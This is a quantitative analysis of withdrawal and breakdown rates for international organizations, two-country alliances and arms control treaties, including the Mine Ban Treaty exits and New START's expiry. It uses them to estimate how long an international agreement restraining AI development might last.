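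The evidence is mixed on whether strong institutions drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that organizations with more authority did not lose members more often. Bang-Jensen found that precise obligations and the transfer of decisions to an independent body both made withdrawal from treaties more likely, while procedures for settling disputes may have made it less likely. A verifiable AI agreement would need precise limits and a strong inspectorate, so if Bang-Jensen's result carries over, the features that make cheating harder would also make open departure more common. Those features may still be worth including, because other governments can respond to a departure they know about.

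In two-thirds of withdrawals, the departing government wanted to negotiate a change, and about 90% of threats to withdraw were not carried out. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, but he kept it in after winning lower costs. A forecaster who counted threats as failures would therefore greatly overestimate the failure rate.

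Half of the countries that withdraw eventually return to the same organization. Counting these departures as interruptions and halving the failure rate is harder to justify for an AI agreement than for an organization with no deadline, because the absences can be long. Between 1919 and 2011 the United States left 12 organizations and later rejoined six. According to dates in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, it returned to the International Labour Organization five years after announcing its withdrawal, to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after 20 years, and to a council on marine science after 52. The shortest of these gaps is as long as the whole pause in the Plan A scenario.

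### The American withdrawals of 2026

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also argue that withdrawals are not increasing. Withdrawals across all countries have averaged three or four a year since 1914, with no upward trend over the last 10 to 15 years, even though states now hold many more memberships. Recent American policy is a hard test of this claim. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies.

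Only six of the 66 bodies, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc, meet the dataset's definition of a formal organization. Most of the others are forums, funds, coalitions or programmes. A few, such as the United Nations University, don't have states as members, so the United States has no membership to withdraw from. The United States is staying in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence.

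Even six departures would exceed the usual yearly total for the whole world, and the United States had never left more than two formal organizations in a year. It has also left the World Health Organization, and its departure from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026. If all eight departures go through within about two years, the country will have given up roughly 4% of its memberships a year, more than 20 times its long-run rate. Some may not, since a government can cancel a withdrawal during the notice period.

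The claim about the trend still holds, because a burst of withdrawals by one country is not a trend. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point to earlier peaks in 1935–40, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and in 1949–52, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organizations. Both peaks passed, but they came when relations between great powers were collapsing, which is also when an agreement to restrain a powerful technology would be under the most strain. An average over a century gives little idea of the withdrawal rate in such years.

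### When a departure kills an organization

In a 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined the survival of 532 organizations, of which 136 died. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much an event multiplies the risk of death after adjusting for differences such as an organization's size and region. The estimated risk was about 1.6 times as high in the year after any member withdrew, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that withdrawals do not on average increase the risk.

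The data are too thin to rule out a large effect. Based on the model's standard error, the 95% limits on that multiplier are about 0.4 and 6.4, so a typical withdrawal might halve the risk of death or multiply it by six. Withdrawals occurred in only 252 organization-years, and at the ordinary death rate of 0.7% a year, fewer than two organizations would die in the year after a withdrawal, too few to estimate the effect precisely. Only 13% of withdrawals preceded the organization's death at any later date. Only 7% of the organizations that died had previously lost a member this way, so most deaths evidently had other causes.

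Departures by founding members did show a significant effect, multiplying an organization's risk of death by about 5.3. The limits are again wide, from 1.4 to nearly 20, and the estimate probably rests on two or three deaths. It is also unclear whether the departures caused the deaths. Founders left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, for example, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

Oddly, the withdrawal of an economically powerful member seemed to reduce an organization's risk of death almost to zero. Such an extreme estimate most likely means that no organization in the sample died in the year after such a withdrawal. Over longer periods, five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member did die. One was the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore, which collapsed after Australia, the largest producer, announced its departure in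 1991. The authors suggest that in other cases the remaining members reformed the organization or became more united. Schmidt similarly found that a state's withdrawal from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform it, but hinders reform elsewhere.

The bauxite association is the closest of these cases to an AI agreement, because limits on production serve no purpose once the biggest producer is free to ignore them. The United States and China would be both founders and powerful members of an AI agreement. One of the study's two findings about such states suggests they would be more likely to withdraw, and the other suggests they would be less likely.

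### Do departures spread?

Schmidt's totals suggest that withdrawals cluster. The 572 unilateral exits were from only 222 of the 2,579 treaties, whereas exits spread at random would have affected about 510. Treaties with many members would have more exits even if one exit didn't encourage others, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Schmidt thinks exits are contagious, so the main analysis uses only the first exit from each treaty.

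Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider most withdrawals isolated events, except those by powerful states. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. The United States had announced its departure from the same organization in 1995, taking away a quarter of the budget, but Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms that followed. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, does not expect other countries to follow the recent American exits, because their public support for global cooperation has held up.

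States can also leave at around the same time without copying one another. Members of the International Whaling Commission left in clusters because the same changes in whaling rules had angered them. A shared grievance can mislead forecasters as much as copying can, because in both cases the years without withdrawals are a poor guide to how many states will leave once one does.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

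The Mine Ban Treaty, whose members give up using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel landmines, is a recent example of withdrawal from a restraint agreement. It came into force in March 1999, and no member left for 26 years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty and had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the five departures became final between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. A member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension.

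Suppose a forecaster had estimated the withdrawal rate in early June 2025. With an average of about 150 members over 26 years, the treaty had accumulated some 3,900 member-years without a withdrawal. Adding one imaginary failure, as Sevilla and Erdil recommend, gives a rate of 1/3,900, or 0.026% a year for each member. With about 165 members, the forecast for the next year would have been:

| Forecast from the quiet years | Best guess | Upper 95% limit (rule of three) |
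|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate per member | 0.026% | 0.077% |
| Expected withdrawals in the next year | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Chance of at least one | 4% | 12% |
| Chance of five or more, if members decide independently | about 1 in 900 million | about 1 in 4 million |

The forecast of a 4% chance of a first withdrawal was reasonable. Events that unlikely do happen, and 26 years without a withdrawal could not have justified a much lower figure. The forecast for five or more withdrawals was badly wrong, and using the cautious upper limit barely improved it. The mistake was to treat 3,900 member-years as 3,900 separate tests of the treaty. Most members had little reason to fear a land invasion, so most of those years gave no information about what a member would do if it felt threatened.

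A forecast would have been better if it had considered which members were under threat. Eight members had a land border with Russia: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine and Belarus. Between the invasion of February 2022 and August 2025, five of the eight gave notice of withdrawal in about 28 member-years, a rate of 18% a year. None of the more than 150 other members did. Choosing the group after the event exaggerates the rate, but anyone could have listed Russia's neighbours in 2022. Lithuania's departure from the similar treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025 was another warning.

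Another option is to count waves of withdrawal from the treaty as a whole. One wave in about 27 years is a rate of 3.7% a year, but with only one event the 95% limits run from 0.1% to 21%. Dividing the five withdrawals by about 4,000 member-years gives 0.13%, which looks safer and more precise but describes the same episode. The treaty still has more than 150 members, but it lost several of the members most likely to fight a war in which they would want mines.

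## How often international organizations and military alliances end

Some agreements survive the loss of members, as the Mine Ban Treaty has, but others end outright. Political scientists have counted how often international organizations and military alliances do. In an average year, about 1% of organizations and 7% of two-country alliances end, though many of those endings are not failures. Few of these organizations and alliances were restraint regimes, but each record covers thousands of years of combined exposure, more than any list of restraint regimes could.

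### Organizations since 1815

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. The study's definition of an organization is close to the one in the withdrawal data, so it excludes two-country commissions and bodies that another organization set up.

The 218 organizations that ended lasted 23 years on average. Forty-seven of them ended within ten years of their founding and about half within twenty. The average leaves out the organizations still operating in 2015, including 11 of the 24 founded before 1900.

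A yearly rate needs the survivors' exposure too. The later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), *What kills international organisations?*, puts the average age of the surviving organizations at 31 years in 1999. Those organizations were about 47 by 2015, and a few younger ones bring the average down to perhaps 45. The calculation is then:

- organizations that ended: 218 × 23 = 5,014 years
- organizations still operating: 343 × 45 = 15,435 years
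- yearly rate: 218 / 20,449 = 1.1%

The estimate would change only slightly if the survivors' average age were 40 (1.2% a year) or 50 (1.0%). At 1.1% a year, an organization has a 73% chance of lasting 30 years.

### Five ways for an organization to end

Whether 1.1% is a failure rate depends on how the organizations ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni distinguishes five routes:

| Route | Endings | Example |
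|---|---|---|
| Succession by a new organization | 61 | League of Nations, 1946 |
| Dissolution by the members | 58 | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| Disuse, meaning ten years without activity | 48 | Elbe and Oder river commissions, after 1936 |
| Merger with or absorption by another organization | 40 | Two European space agencies, 1975 |
| Expiry of the founding treaty | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

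How a handful of others ended is unknown. Successions and mergers make up 101 of the 218 endings, or 46%. Excluding them leaves 117 endings, cuts the yearly rate by almost half, to 0.6%, and raises the chance of lasting 30 years from 73% to 84%.

There is a good case for not counting absorbed organizations as deaths. The International Bureau of Education, which collected and shared research on schooling, joined UNESCO in 1969 and kept much of its independence. The dataset counts this as a death, although the later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the bureau as a typical survivor of the Second World War. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organizations that ended and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over into other bodies in 21 cases.

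But the lower rate also leaves out the League of Nations, because the United Nations formally took over some of its functions. According to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, the League had shrunk from 58 members to 23 by the time it dissolved. It had also failed to prevent a second world war. A method that doesn't count the League as a failure is too lenient, at least for an agreement where a gap of a few years could be disastrous.

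The discount also varies by subject. Technical organizations are the most likely to end through succession or merger, since countries still need common standards for weights, measures and the like. Security and economic organizations more often dissolve or fall into disuse. Halving the rate is therefore probably too large a discount for a body meant to restrain a military technology.

### Good decades and bad decades

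The 1.1% average hides large changes over time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports the share of organizations that ended in each decade. If D is that share, the equivalent constant yearly rate is

h = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/10)

In the 1940s, for instance, 29% of organizations ended, which is 3.4% a year.

| Decade | Share that ended | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1920s | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.9% |
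| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1950s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 1960s | 16% | 1.7% |
| 1970s | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% |

These figures include successions and mergers. An organization that faced the average rates of the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s had a 43% chance of surviving all three decades, compared with 72% for one that faced the average rates of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

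Dividing all failures and replacements by all organization-years gives a rate of 1.1% a year, while weighting the ten decades equally gives 1.8%. The first figure is lower because recent decades, which were mostly calmer, had far more organizations and so supply most of the organization-years. The 1.1% describes a typical organization-year in the past, but 1.8% may be the better starting point for someone who doesn't know what kind of decade is coming.

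The estimated rate also depends on where the periods begin and end. The later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni groups years by political events instead of by calendar decade, and finds that organizations ended at a rate of 35% per decade between 1914 and 1923, or about 4.2% a year. None ended in the next five years. The periods with many endings also differ by region. Europe lost 78% of its organizations in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s, while Africa's worst decades were the 1950s and 1960s, when colonies were becoming independent. Because the endings come in bursts, the average rate is less certain than the large total of 218 endings suggests.

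### Which organizations are most at risk

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox model, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did for withdrawals, to separate the effects of an organization's subject, region and size. The model assumes that the hazard rate at age t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that depends only on age, each x is a feature of the organization, and each b is a coefficient that the model estimates from the data. For example, x might be 1 for a security organization and 0 for an economic one. A coefficient of 0.581 then means that security organizations have exp(0.581), or about 1.8, times the hazard rate of economic ones of the same age and with the same other features. The method needs no assumption about how the baseline changes with age, but it gives only ratios. Turning a ratio into a yearly rate requires a rate from somewhere else.

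She ran the model twice, first counting every ending as a death and then treating successions and mergers as survival. These are the hazard rates compared with economic organizations:

| Subject | Every ending counts | Successions and mergers count as survival |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Courts and tribunals | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Social welfare | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
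| Technical and scientific | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |
| General purpose | 0.4 times | 0.6 times |

The figure of 1.8 for security is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 3.1. The result for courts could easily be due to chance. The low rate for technical organizations is more reliable because it appears in both versions of the model.

An AI inspectorate could belong in either the security or the technical category. Its daily work would be technical, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies last partly because they rarely affect the balance of power between states. A body that decides who may train a powerful AI would affect that balance. The security category also includes disarmament organizations, so its higher rate is the safer assumption.

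The results on region are harder to interpret. In the first version of the model, European organizations are about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and African and American ones about six times. In the second, the European figure drops to 2.3 times, and none of the regional differences is statistically significant. The model also has a separate term for membership restricted by geography, which nearly all regional organizations have, and that term lowers the hazard rate about twentyfold. Such large effects in opposite directions suggest that the two features overlap too much for the model to estimate their effects separately. The difference is smaller in the raw figures, where 41% of regional organizations have ended, compared with 28% of global ones.

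Larger organizations also seem to last longer. Every ten additional members are associated with a 27% lower hazard rate when all types of ending are counted. But the model uses each organization's membership when it ended or, for survivors, the latest count, and survivors have had more time to recruit. Fourteen organizations that survived both world wars and still exist grew from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125 in 2015. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that success may attract members rather than result from having more of them.

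Measuring size before a crisis avoids much of this problem. Organizations that survived the First World War had an average of 14 members in 1914, compared with seven for those that didn't. For the Second World War, the averages were much closer, at 23 and 20. Size therefore offers some protection, but probably less than the model implies, and least when the great powers are fighting each other.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, define size more broadly. They call an organization major if it includes at least half the world's states, has strong powers such as a court, or employs at least 50 people. In their dataset, a different one covering 534 organizations, 16 of 153 major organizations had died, compared with 124 of 381 minor ones. They do not count replaced or absorbed organizations as dead. Of the 49 organizations with at least 300 staff,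 only one had died.

A manual check of the records then raised the number of major deaths to 21. One addition was the International Refugee Organization, which had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 but had been missing from the major group because the databases had no staff figure for it. The corrections raise the share of major organizations that have died from 10% to about 14%. If the average major organization has been under observation for 40 years, that is about 0.3% a year. The rate is encouraging for a well-funded inspectorate, but organizations often become large because governments value them, so hiring 300 inspectors would not by itself make an unpopular agreement last.

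### What finally kills an organization

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues in the later study that organizations usually end when an outside shock hits them while they are already vulnerable because they are small, young or involved in politically sensitive work. Between 1939 and 1949, 15 of 39 non-technical organizations ended, compared with 4 of 25 technical ones. Over those 11 years, the failure rates were about 4.3% a year for non-technical organizations and 1.6% for technical ones.

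She also expected a broad mandate and strong central powers to help organizations survive, since both should make it easier to adapt. The evidence was mixed. The organizations that ended in the 1940s had slightly stronger central powers than the survivors, but in the calmer years from 1968 to 1978 the survivors had slightly stronger ones.

Her case studies suggest that financial independence helps an organization survive, a factor the statistics only partly measure. The European Commission for the Danube could collect tolls from ships and borrow money privately, and it survived a near-bankruptcy during the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 by issuing bonds. But financial independence couldn't protect it from a great power that wanted to end it. Germany stopped cooperating in 1936 and declared the commission dissolved in 1940, and the Soviet Union blocked its revival after the war.

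The Bank for International Settlements had even worse prospects. Governments founded it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. Reparations ended two years later, the bank's members fought on opposite sides of the Second World War, and in 1944 delegates at the conference that created the International Monetary Fund called for the bank's liquidation. It survived because it earned its own income and European central bankers wanted a place to cooperate, and it still exists today.

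The bank shows how data on organizations' survival could mislead when applied to an AI agreement. The arrangement that the bank was mainly set up to run collapsed after two years, but the dataset records the bank as surviving for more than 80. An AI inspectorate could similarly keep its building, staff and annual conference long after governments had abandoned the limits it was supposed to enforce.

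### Alliances between two countries

Alliance data come closer to measuring whether governments kept their promises. Leeds and Savun followed their 304 two-country alliances until the end of 2001, with these results:

| Outcome | Alliances | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation or early cancellation by one side | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation of the main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
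| Fulfilment, meaning an end on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member's loss of independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Right-censored | 44 | not reported |

Leeds and Savun count an alliance as violated if a government breaches it or openly cancels it before its scheduled end. Both would usually be failures for a restraint regime, so combining them does little harm.

The paper gives an average duration of 9.3 years for the 260 alliances that ended, which makes 2,418 years of exposure. With 105 violations over that time, the violation rate is 4.3% a year. This is an upper limit because it leaves out the years of the 44 censored alliances. It is probably too high even for the alliances that ended, since the four separate averages in the table imply an overall average of about 10.5 years. That would raise the exposure to about 2,740 years and lower the rate to 3.8%.

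The censored alliances include 27 that were still in force in 2001 and 17 that were replaced by new alliances with the same main obligations. If they lasted 25 years on average, counting them adds 1,100 years and lowers the violation rate to 105/3,840, or 2.7%. That assumption seems about right, because the paper's statistical models use 3,878 alliance-years, which also gives 2.7%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows only for chance, is 2.2% to 3.3%.

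At a violation rate of 2.7% a year, an alliance that could end only through violation would have a 44% chance of lasting 30 years and a 56% chance of ending before then. Most alliances had other ways to end, and counting these as competing risks lowers the chance of ending in violation within 30 years to about 35%. The 56% figure is the relevant one for a restraint regime that has to last the full 30 years and can't end early by completing its work.

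Some renegotiations should also count as failures, because in 39 of the 75 cases the new agreement was weaker than the old one. Adding these to the violations gives 144 failures and a rate of 3.7% a year. An alliance that expired on schedule may also have lost its value before then, because the fulfilled group includes cases where the members chose not to renew. If all 47 of those were failures, which is surely too pessimistic, the rate would be 4.9% a year.

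The sample is an imperfect guide to restraint agreements. Leeds and Savun left out pure non-aggression pacts, which are promises to refrain from something, because they require no active cooperation. Most alliances also promise help in a war that may never come, so they can go untested for decades, whereas a government that has agreed not to build a certain kind of AI could break its promise on any day. However, keeping a promise to fight can lead to many thousands of deaths, which is a greater sacrifice than holding back a research programme.

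### What makes an alliance fail

Leeds and Savun start from the idea that governments sign alliances they expect to benefit from, so an alliance becomes vulnerable when circumstances change after it is signed. They compared each year's conditions with those at the start of the alliance and estimated a separate Cox model for each kind of ending:

| Change | Violation or renegotiation | Violation alone |
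|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power shifts by more than 10% | 88% more likely | 154% more likely |
| A member's political institutions change noticeably | 53% more likely | 76% more likely |
| The outside threat to a member falls by more than 30% | 62% more likely | no clear effect |
| A member forms an alliance with another country | 226% more likely | 119% more likely |

The last result is probably exaggerated, as the paper acknowledges, because a government that already wants to leave an alliance may look for a new partner first. The result for threat has the same direction with cut-offs other than 30%, but it is no longer statistically significant. It does fit the history of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led anti-communist alliance that lost its purpose when the United States and China became friendlier.

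The finding about shifts in power is the most troubling one for an AI agreement between the United States and China. A 10% change in a country's share of world power is small, and over 30 years almost any large country's share will rise or fall by at least that much. Either change matters, because a weaker partner is less useful and a stronger one needs less help. The average rate of 2.7% already includes many alliances that had been through such a shift, so applying the full increase on top of it would count part of the effect twice.

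Domestic upheaval can end many agreements at once, as when the Soviet government repudiated all of Russia's alliances in 1917. But in 1991 Russia's new government promised to honour every Soviet agreement. The type of government seems to affect how much a change of leadership endangers an alliance. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, an analysis of two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001, found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when the groups supporting their leaders changed, while democracies were not.

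Leeds and Savun estimate that democratic membership lowers the risk of violation by 55%, and that alliances between a major and a minor power have a 59% lower risk than alliances between equals. Nearly half the alliances in the sample were unequal, so an average rate of 2.7% implies nearly 4% for alliances between equals and about 1.5% for unequal alliances. An agreement between the United States and China would be between equals, only one of which is a democracy.

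Governments have more control over the design of an agreement. Alliances that also promised cooperation on non-military matters, such as trade or borders, were 62% less likely to end in violation, presumably because a government that broke the military promise stood to lose the other benefits too. An AI agreement might copy this by making trade in advanced chips conditional on compliance. Formal ratification had no clear effect on violation, though ratified alliances were harder to renegotiate. A fixed term more than doubled the rate of renegotiation but barely changed the rate of violation.

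Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in violation, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that ambitious commitments may lead to early quarrels. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya planned to merge their armed forces, but the plan soon collapsed because they disagreed about how to carry it out. Bang-Jensen similarly found that precise obligations and independent decision-making in treaties were associated with more withdrawals.

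These design effects may not be causal. Friendly governments may be more willing to link several subjects in one agreement, and suspicious ones may insist on closer coordination. If so, the friendliness or suspicion would explain the difference, and copying the clause would achieve little. Leeds and Savun say their method can't separate the two explanations.

### Why alliances end sooner than organizations

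The two records give very different yearly rates, even after allowing for different definitions of failure:

| Record and definition of failure | Failures | Exposure in years | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations: ended without successor or merger | 117 | about 20,400 | 0.6% | 84% |
| Organizations: ended in any way | 218 | about 20,400 | 1.1% | 73% |
| Alliances: violation | 105 | 3,878 | 2.7% | 44% |
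| Alliances: violation or weaker terms | 144 | 3,878 | 3.7% | 33% |
| Alliances: ended in any way | 260 | 3,878 | 6.7% | 13% |

Planned endings account for part of the difference between the 1.1% rate for organizations and the 6.7% rate for alliances. Seventy per cent of the alliances had a fixed term or stated conditions for ending, while most organizations have no end date. Only 4 of the 218 organizations that ended did so because a treaty expired. The alliances' violation rate of 2.7% is therefore a fairer comparison, but still more than four times the 0.6% rate at which organizations ended without a successor.

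An alliance between two countries also ends as soon as either one leaves, whereas an organization with 20 members can continue without one of them. This explains only part of the difference in how often they end, because governments are evidently much more willing to break an alliance than to leave an organization. If each partner is responsible for half the violations, each has about a 1.4% yearly chance of breaking the alliance. The chance that a given member leaves a given international organization is about 0.04% a year, roughly 35 times lower.

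Subject and period probably explain more of the difference. Multiplying the 0.6% rate for organizations by the security multiplier of 1.8 gives about 1%. Most of the exposure in the organizational record also comes from the calm decades after 1970, while the alliance record starts in 1816 and is probably spread more evenly across good and bad periods. Giving each decade equal weight raised the rate for organizations by a factor of 1.7. Applying that factor here brings the estimate to about 1.8%, which closes more than half of the gap between 0.6% and the 2.7% rate for alliances. This rough calculation suggests that a security organization in an average decade of the twentieth century was not much less likely to end than an alliance.

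The rest of the gap may come from what each dataset counts as an ending. An organization counts as surviving if its members still meet, even when they ignore its rules. An alliance usually counts as ended when one partner breaks a central promise, unless both sides confirm that it continues. Alliance endings are more relevant to a government that wants to know whether its rival will build a forbidden AI, even though an inspectorate would look much more like one of the organizations.

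## How long arms control agreements have lasted

Arms control agreements are the closest historical match to an AI agreement. In both, rival governments promise not to build or keep something that would give them a military advantage, and a government that cheats gains most while its rival is still holding back. But there are very few arms control agreements. Twenty of the best-known from the past century have 575 years of exposure between them, compared with about 20,400 in the record of international organizations and 3,878 in the record of alliances. Only seven of the twenty broke down.

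### Conventional arms control in Europe

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) contains the most systematic list, with 29 agreements on conventional arms (weapons that aren't nuclear, chemical or biological) from 1919 to 2015. The list covers only Europe and mostly leaves out nuclear weapons. To qualify, an agreement had to be formal, involve states that were rivals or recently had been, and limit the number or location of at least one state's forces. The list excludes proposals, tacit understandings and unilateral cuts. It also excludes humanitarian bans such as the Mine Ban Treaty, because they don't try to settle the military balance between rivals.

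Ten of the 29 agreements are in force and 16 are no longer valid. Of the other three, one was replaced, one is suspended and one never took effect. Some of the agreements that are no longer valid were successful. For example, Lippert counts the 1923 agreement that demilitarized the borders of Thrace as a success, although it lapsed long ago. A longer version of the list, which separates the peace treaties that followed each world war, has 37 agreements that took effect. He rates 18 of these as successes, 4 as moderate successes and 10 as failures, and considers the other 5 overtaken by events. Even the legal status of an old agreement can be unclear. One of his tables lists the demilitarization of the Dodecanese islands in the Aegean as in force, while another lists it as no longer valid.

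*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) lists the durations of 19 agreements, which total 558 years if those still standing are counted up to 2024. Ten of the 19 failed, including two naval treaties that Lippert treats as lasting until war broke out in 1939. The failure rate is therefore 10/558, or 1.8% a year, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 3.3%.

This average combines two very different kinds of agreement. Some limit what a state may own anywhere, such as its number of warships or tanks. Others restrict only a particular place, such as an island or a border zone. Using Lippert's classification, the rates are:

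| What the agreement limits | Agreements | Failures | Years | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's whole arsenal | 8 | 7 | 120 | 5.8% | 2.3% to 12% |
| A place, or no fixed numbers | 11 | 3 | 438 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 2.0% |

The only arsenal agreement still in effect is one made in 1996 between Balkan states, none of them a great power. The low rate for the other group depends heavily on three old agreements, covering the Spitsbergen archipelago, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits, which supply 295 of its 438 years. The higher rate for arsenal agreements is more relevant to AI, because a data centre can go almost anywhere and an AI agreement would therefore have to apply to a country's whole territory. Excluding the treaties that the victors of the First World War imposed on the losers, that rate is still 5.8% a year (6/104).

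### Twenty agreements between rivals

Lippert's list excludes most of the agreements people have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear weapons, so the table below adds the main nuclear treaties and the worldwide bans. Every agreement in the table took effect and included at least two great powers that were or became rivals. The table omits treaties that were signed but never took effect, such as START II.

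In this count, an agreement starts in the year it entered into force. It ends in the year it expired, another treaty replaced it, or a great power whose restraint was central to it stopped being bound by its limits. Its age is the end year minus the start year, with 2026 as the end year for agreements still in force. A breach doesn't end an agreement if the members still treat it as binding, and neither does the departure of a smaller member, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

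| Agreement | What it restrained | In force | Years | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships, aircraft carriers | 1923–1936 | 13 | Several | Breakdown: Japan gave notice |
| First London Naval Treaty | Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | 1930–1936 | 6 | Several | Expiry |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | Size of the German navy | 1935–1939 | 4 | Two | Breakdown: Germany renounced it |
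| Second London Naval Treaty | Size and guns of new warships | 1937–1939 | 2 | Several | Breakdown: war |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 1961– | 65 | Many | Standing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests above ground and under water | 1963– | 63 | Many | Standing |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967– | 59 | Many | Standing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970– | 56 | Many | Standing |
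| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 1972– | 54 | Many | Standing |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | 5 | Two | Expiry |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences | 1972–2002 | 30 | Two | Breakdown: US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 1975– | 51 | Many | Standing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Medium-range land-based missiles | 1988–2019 | 31 | Two | Breakdown: US withdrew |
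| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Large underground nuclear tests | 1990– | 36 | Two | Standing |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Tanks, artillery, aircraft | 1992–2007 | 15 | Many | Breakdown: Russia suspended it |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | 15 | Two | Expiry |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 1997– | 29 | Many | Standing |
| Open Skies Treaty | Secrecy, by allowing surveillance flights | 2002–2020 | 18 | Many | Breakdown: US withdrew |
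| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | 2003–2011 | 8 | Two | Replaced by New START |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | 15 | Two | Expiry |

Several of these entries are disputable. Lippert says the Washington treaty expired, but under its terms it would have continued past 1936 if Japan had not given notice two years earlier. He dates the end of the first London treaty to the war in 1939, although its limits on the size of fleets ran out in 1936. START I and the INF Treaty are listed as having two members, although other former Soviet republics also took on obligations under them.

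Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023, but only the first suspension is treated here as the end of the agreement. In 2007 Russia declared itself free of the treaty's limits. In 2023 it stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would stay within the numerical limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress. Coding New START as a breakdown in 2023 would raise the number of breakdowns from seven to eight.

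### The rate for the whole table

The twenty agreements have a total of 575 years of exposure, including 413 from the eight still standing. Seven breakdowns in 575 years is a rate of 1.2% a year, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.5%. At 1.2%, an agreement has a 69% chance of lasting 30 years. That chance is 86% at the low end of the interval and 47% at the high end.

The 1.2% rate is about twice the rate at which international organizations ended without a successor (0.6%) and less than half the rate at which partners violated alliances (2.7%). Whether 1.2% is the right figure depends on how one classifies expired treaties.

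### Does an expired treaty count as a failure?

Four of the agreements expired on schedule, in very different circumstances. SALT I had a five-year term (Masters and Baumgartner, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*), and both sides kept observing its limits while they negotiated the next treaty. New START replaced START I after a gap of 14 months. The second London treaty was a weak successor to the first because Japan refused to join and the new treaty dropped the limits on total fleet size.

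New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States had not replied by then (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking about a successor agreement. If they conclude one soon, New START's expiry will look more like START I's.

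| What counts as a failure | Failures | Yearly rate | 95% interval | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns only | 7 | 1.2% | 0.5% to 2.5% | 69% |
| Also expiry with a weak successor or none | 9 | 1.6% | 0.7% to 3.0% | 63% |
| Also every other expiry | 11 | 1.9% | 1.0% to 3.4% | 56% |

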